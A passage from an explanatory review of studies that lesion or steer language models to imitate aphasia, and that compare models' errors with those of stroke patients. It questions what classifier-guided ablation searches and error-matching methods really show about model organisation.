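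They then asked a model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They switched off attention heads one at a time and ranked them by how aphasic the resulting text scored on the classifier. Next they switched off more and more heads in that order until the classifier gave the target (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or aphasia of any type) a probability above 0.5. Finally they restored any heads they could without losing the effect. The search succeeded in 38 of the 42 combinations of seven models, two prompts and three targets. With 101 heads switched off, one model's Cinderella story included "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

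The classifier that declared success had also chosen the lesions, so the 38 successes are weak evidence that the models contain anything corresponding to a type of aphasia. One of the models, Llama-2-13B, has 1,600 heads. Suppose that switching off any one of them had a 1 in 500 chance of producing an answer that the classifier mistook for Broca's aphasia. If the chances were independent, at least one such answer would turn up with probability

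1 − 0.998¹⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

and combining heads gives the search many more attempts. It is the same problem as picking the most extreme patient from a large clinic. The comparison with other methods has a similar bias. Searches guided by similarity to patients' transcripts, or by related statistics, succeeded in only two to ten settings, but the classifier judged those too, and they had not been trying to satisfy it.

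Human experts, who provide a partial check on the classifier, agreed with it on 90 per cent of the lesioned models' answers, so the answers did resemble the speech of patients. The researchers used new prompts to test separately whether the lesions had disabled a lasting ability, since a patient with Broca's aphasia has it when talking about sandwiches as well as Cinderella. On the new prompts, the lesions still damaged the models' language in general, but the "Broca" and "Wernicke" lesions produced the intended type of aphasia in only one of 184 answers.

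The "Broca" and "Wernicke" lesions also overlapped. In the same model and for the same story, they shared a median of 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times as many as expected by chance. When switching off a head made an answer more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made it more like Wernicke's too. Restoring a single head often removed the aphasic style, but 80 per cent of the resulting answers were scrambles and only 13 per cent were normal speech. This would be surprising if the lesion had cleanly removed a module for grammar or meaning.

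The researchers had more success with steering, which adds a pattern to the activity of an undamaged model. They calculated the pattern from the difference between the model's activity when reading patients' transcripts and when reading healthy people's. On new prompts, the classifier labeled 67 of 153 steered answers as the intended type, compared with one of 139 answers from the same models when lesioned. The models evidently represent something about how each group of patients speaks, but steering makes them imitate that speech and doesn't show the effect of losing a component.

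Researchers could check how much the search itself contributes by running it with a meaningless target, such as a classifier trained on transcripts with shuffled labels. If the search reached that target nearly as often as the real one, researchers would learn very little about the model from its success with the real one.

### From a model's errors to a patient's brain

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) wanted a standard from outside the model. They first used the proportions of six kinds of error made by stroke patients to predict how much damage each patient had in 24 brain regions. They had usable data from 214 patients for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. The errors explained at most 26 per cent of the variation in damage to any region.

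They then added random noise to single layers of LLaVA, the model from the naming study, and used its errors to predict a brain lesion. For each damaged version of the model, they found the five patients with the most similar errors and compared those patients' average lesion with the predicted one. The match was better than the average for random groups of five patients in 67.1 per cent of naming conditions and 68.3 per cent of sentence conditions, against 50 per cent by chance. The improvement was small, with a median gain in correlation of 0.07 for naming and 0.08 for sentences.

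The rest of the procedure uses nothing from LLaVA except the proportions of its errors. If randomly generated proportions happened to resemble the errors of five patients, the prediction method would probably predict damage somewhat like theirs, because it learned from those same patients. The random proportions would then also outperform the random groups of patients. The result therefore shows that LLaVA's errors fall within the human range, but reveals little about how LLaVA is organised. Invented error profiles would be a fairer baseline than random patients.

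The same problem affects the study's most striking pattern. When LLaVA made mostly errors of meaning, the method predicted more damage to the brain's lower language pathway, and when it made mostly errors of sound, more damage to the upper one. Fridriksson and colleagues warn that this may be "inherited from the training data", meaning the data from patients, who already show this pattern. They suggest working in the opposite direction, by starting from patients' errors and finding which layers of the model produce similar ones. If patients with different problems consistently matched different layers, that would be evidence about the model. (Two of the researchers have stakes in companies that hold patents related to the method.)

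### Function, location and resemblance

These studies disagree partly because they make different kinds of claim. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, measured location and function separately. They compared circuits for five tasks that test correct language, such as grammar, with circuits for five that test reasoning or knowledge. The two groups overlapped little, but the language circuits also overlapped little with one another, so they did not share a single location. They then switched off everything outside one task's circuit and tested what remained on another task. Language circuits did other language tasks better than they did reasoning tasks. Circuits in different places can therefore do similar work, so low overlap does not prove that their functions differ.

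By this standard, the overlap that Han and colleagues measured is a finding about location. Their ablations are evidence about function, because they show that neurons important for one task also matter for related ones. Neither result identifies the operation the neurons perform. The "Broca" and "Wernicke" lesions share some heads, which is also a finding about location and is evidence against separate components for the two types. Two other studies support modest claims about function. Wang and colleagues showed that the parts they chose matter for language in general, and Roll and colleagues showed that damaging attention has somewhat different effects from damaging feed-forward blocks.

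The claims that models develop Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, or that their errors correspond to damage in particular brain regions, rest only on a resemblance between the models' errors and patients' errors. This resemblance would become evidence of a shared mechanism if the same lesion produced the same type of error on prompts that weren't used to choose the lesion, and if researchers could predict the errors from what the lesioned part normally does.
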